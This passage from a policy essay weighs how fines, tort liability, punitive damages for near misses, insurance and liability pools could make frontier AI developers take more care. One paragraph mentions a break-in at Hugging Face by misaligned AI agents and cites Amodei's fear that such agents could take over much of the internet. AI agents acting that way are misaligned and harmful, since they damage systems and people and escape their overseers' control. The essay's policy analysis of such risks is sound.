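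Agency guidance or an antitrust exemption could reduce the uncertainty. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission began asking what guidance they should give on collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to protect work on AI safety and security. AI companies have sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

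The suspicion is reasonable because companies that agree to slow down save money on research and have less to fear from newcomers, so they might want such a deal even if AI were harmless. An agreement would be easier to defend if it limited only the riskiest training, did not cover prices, and let outsiders decide when it ended.

### What a million-dollar fine can deter

Three states have passed laws on the most advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting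 in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A company just above that threshold brings in $1 million in about 17 and a half hours, and one with $50 billion in annual revenue does so in under 11 minutes. The version the legislature first passed would have allowed fines ten times as high.

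If the state caught half of all violations and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be $500,000. That would be enough to make a company prepare its reports if doing so cost $300,000 a year. But a month of extra testing would delay about $42 million of revenue for even the smallest company covered. If the company permanently lost only a tenth of that revenue, it would lose more than eight times the expected fine.

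The law can therefore get companies to file documents, but the fine alone won't make them delay a dangerous model. The documents may still be useful because a false report can embarrass a company in front of its customers and give evidence to people who sue it. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI supports all three laws and wants mandatory federal rules too. A company that already tests its models carefully loses little from a rule that makes its rivals test theirs.

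### Who pays when AI causes harm

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people harmed by AI prove their cases. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does part of what the proposal would have done. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that injure people or damage their property. Judges can presume a defect when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. A victim still has to identify a product and a loss, so the directive is better suited to harm from a faulty medical device than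 to the risks of a race between laboratories.

American courts mostly apply ordinary state law on negligence and defective products to AI companies, and the leading cases are about chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including those treating the app as a defective product. The judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death.

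These suits give companies a reason to protect vulnerable users, but a settlement sets no precedent on who is responsible. The suits also concern harm to identifiable people from products already on sale. A company deciding whether to train a more powerful model has to weigh a different kind of risk, because the model might harm millions of people or no one.

Bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue developers for defective designs. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish how the models work and where they fail. A 2026 Illinois bill that OpenAI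 supported, SB 3444, would go further by protecting developers from liability even for mass deaths, as long as they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

Companies already can't pay the full damages for the largest disasters. Such a liability shield would also excuse them from paying for disasters they could afford.

### Damages for near misses

After a large enough catastrophe, there may be nobody left to sue, or no company able to pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts make companies pay for the risk of such a catastrophe in advance, by awarding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse.

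Suppose that each year, a flaw in an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The company could remove the flaw for $2 million a year.

- Ordinary damages for the small accident cost the company $100,000 a year on average. It leaves the flaw in place.
- The disaster adds $10 million a year in expected harm, which nobody could collect afterwards.
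- To make the company bear that cost, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages to each small accident. The company's expected bill rises to $10.1 million a year, so it removes the flaw.

The Hugging Face break-in is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents, misaligned to a similar degree, could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under ordinary law, Hugging Face could claim only for its own losses.

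American courts would have trouble making such awards. They usually require malice or recklessness before they punish a defendant, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and in 2007 that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case. The ratio in the example would have to be 100 to one. At nine to one, the expected bill is only $1 million a year, so the company would leave the flaw in place. A statute could remove the malice requirement, but it is unclear whether it could also avoid the constitutional limits.

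Somebody also has to estimate the chance of the disaster. If a jury put it at one in a million instead of one in 100,000, the award would fall to $100 million and the company would again do nothing. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by more than a factor of ten. Weil's supporters can answer that a rough price is better than none, and that under current law a company pays nothing for a disaster that leaves nobody alive to sue.

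Large awards would also make companies want to hide their near misses. A $1 million fine for failing to report an incident will not persuade a company to report it if the company expects to pay $1 billion once the incident becomes public. Weil's proposal therefore depends on evaluators, whistleblowers or victims who can discover incidents without the company's help. It also depends on a smaller failure happening before any catastrophe, because otherwise there is no earlier case in which to award the damages. Even without such a case, companies that expected large awards might have taken more care from the start.

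### Insurers step back

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, had drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. Insurers mainly fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, which would be harder for them to survive than a large loss by one customer.

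Specialist cover is available for smaller risks. Munich Re and some insurers at Lloyd's of London will pay if a model performs worse than promised, and a few start-ups test a company's AI before insuring it. This gives customers a reason to choose safer products. But the sums are small compared with the possible harm. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed even that figure. Cover of $300 million would pay for 0.1% of the damage from a $300 billion disaster.

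Weil would make insurance compulsory for systems with dangerous abilities. If no insurer offered enough cover, the company could not deploy the system. Supporters see this as a useful test, since a company that cannot persuade any insurer that its model is safe perhaps should not release it. But safe models could fail the test too, because insurers have as little experience with these systems as they had with early nuclear plants.

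In 2024, the researcher Cristian Trout drew on nuclear power to propose that AI developers be strictly liable, up to a limit, for the worst AI accidents. They would have to carry insurance for these accidents, and the government would insure what private companies cannot. An industry pool like the one for American reactors could add to the cover. If five developers each promised up to $10 billion after an accident, the pool would provide up to $50 billion. The company responsible would pay a fifth of the shared bill, whereas a reactor owner pays about 1%, so an AI pool would preserve more of the incentive to be careful.

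One weakness of a small pool is that its members would have to find the money just after an AI disaster, when investors might be pulling their money out of all of them. Reactor owners can keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere, but AI developers might have to switch off their models. Members would also want to inspect one another's safety work, as reactor owners do, and would have to do so without breaking antitrust law.

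### Companies beyond the reach of the courts

Liability in one country slows only the companies its courts can reach. One objection is that if American developers pay for the harm they cause and Chinese ones don't, the most careful companies will fall behind and the danger will remain. Amodei makes a version of this argument against stopping AI development altogether, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

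How much this matters depends on the size of the slowdown. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a foreign rival that no court can reach. If extra care slows the company's progress by 10%, its lead shrinks by about five weeks a year and lasts five years. If care halves its speed, the lead is gone in one year. Liability that leads companies to test better is therefore much easier to defend on these grounds than liability that stops development.

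Liability can also affect companies abroad. A foreign company that wants American customers has to accept American law, and the AI LEAD Act would make foreign developers appoint someone in the United States whom victims could sue. American and British regulators put similar pressure on Japanese banks. American law would have little effect on a foreign company that sells only in its own country, or on one that gives away its models and has no American assets.

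Liability would not affect a military project, because governments can usually claim immunity from lawsuits in foreign courts and a secret programme sells nothing that a court could ban. Developers are also liable only for harm, so one that advances quickly without hurting anyone pays nothing. A company that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead might accept even large expected damages, because the lawsuit would come years after the race was over.
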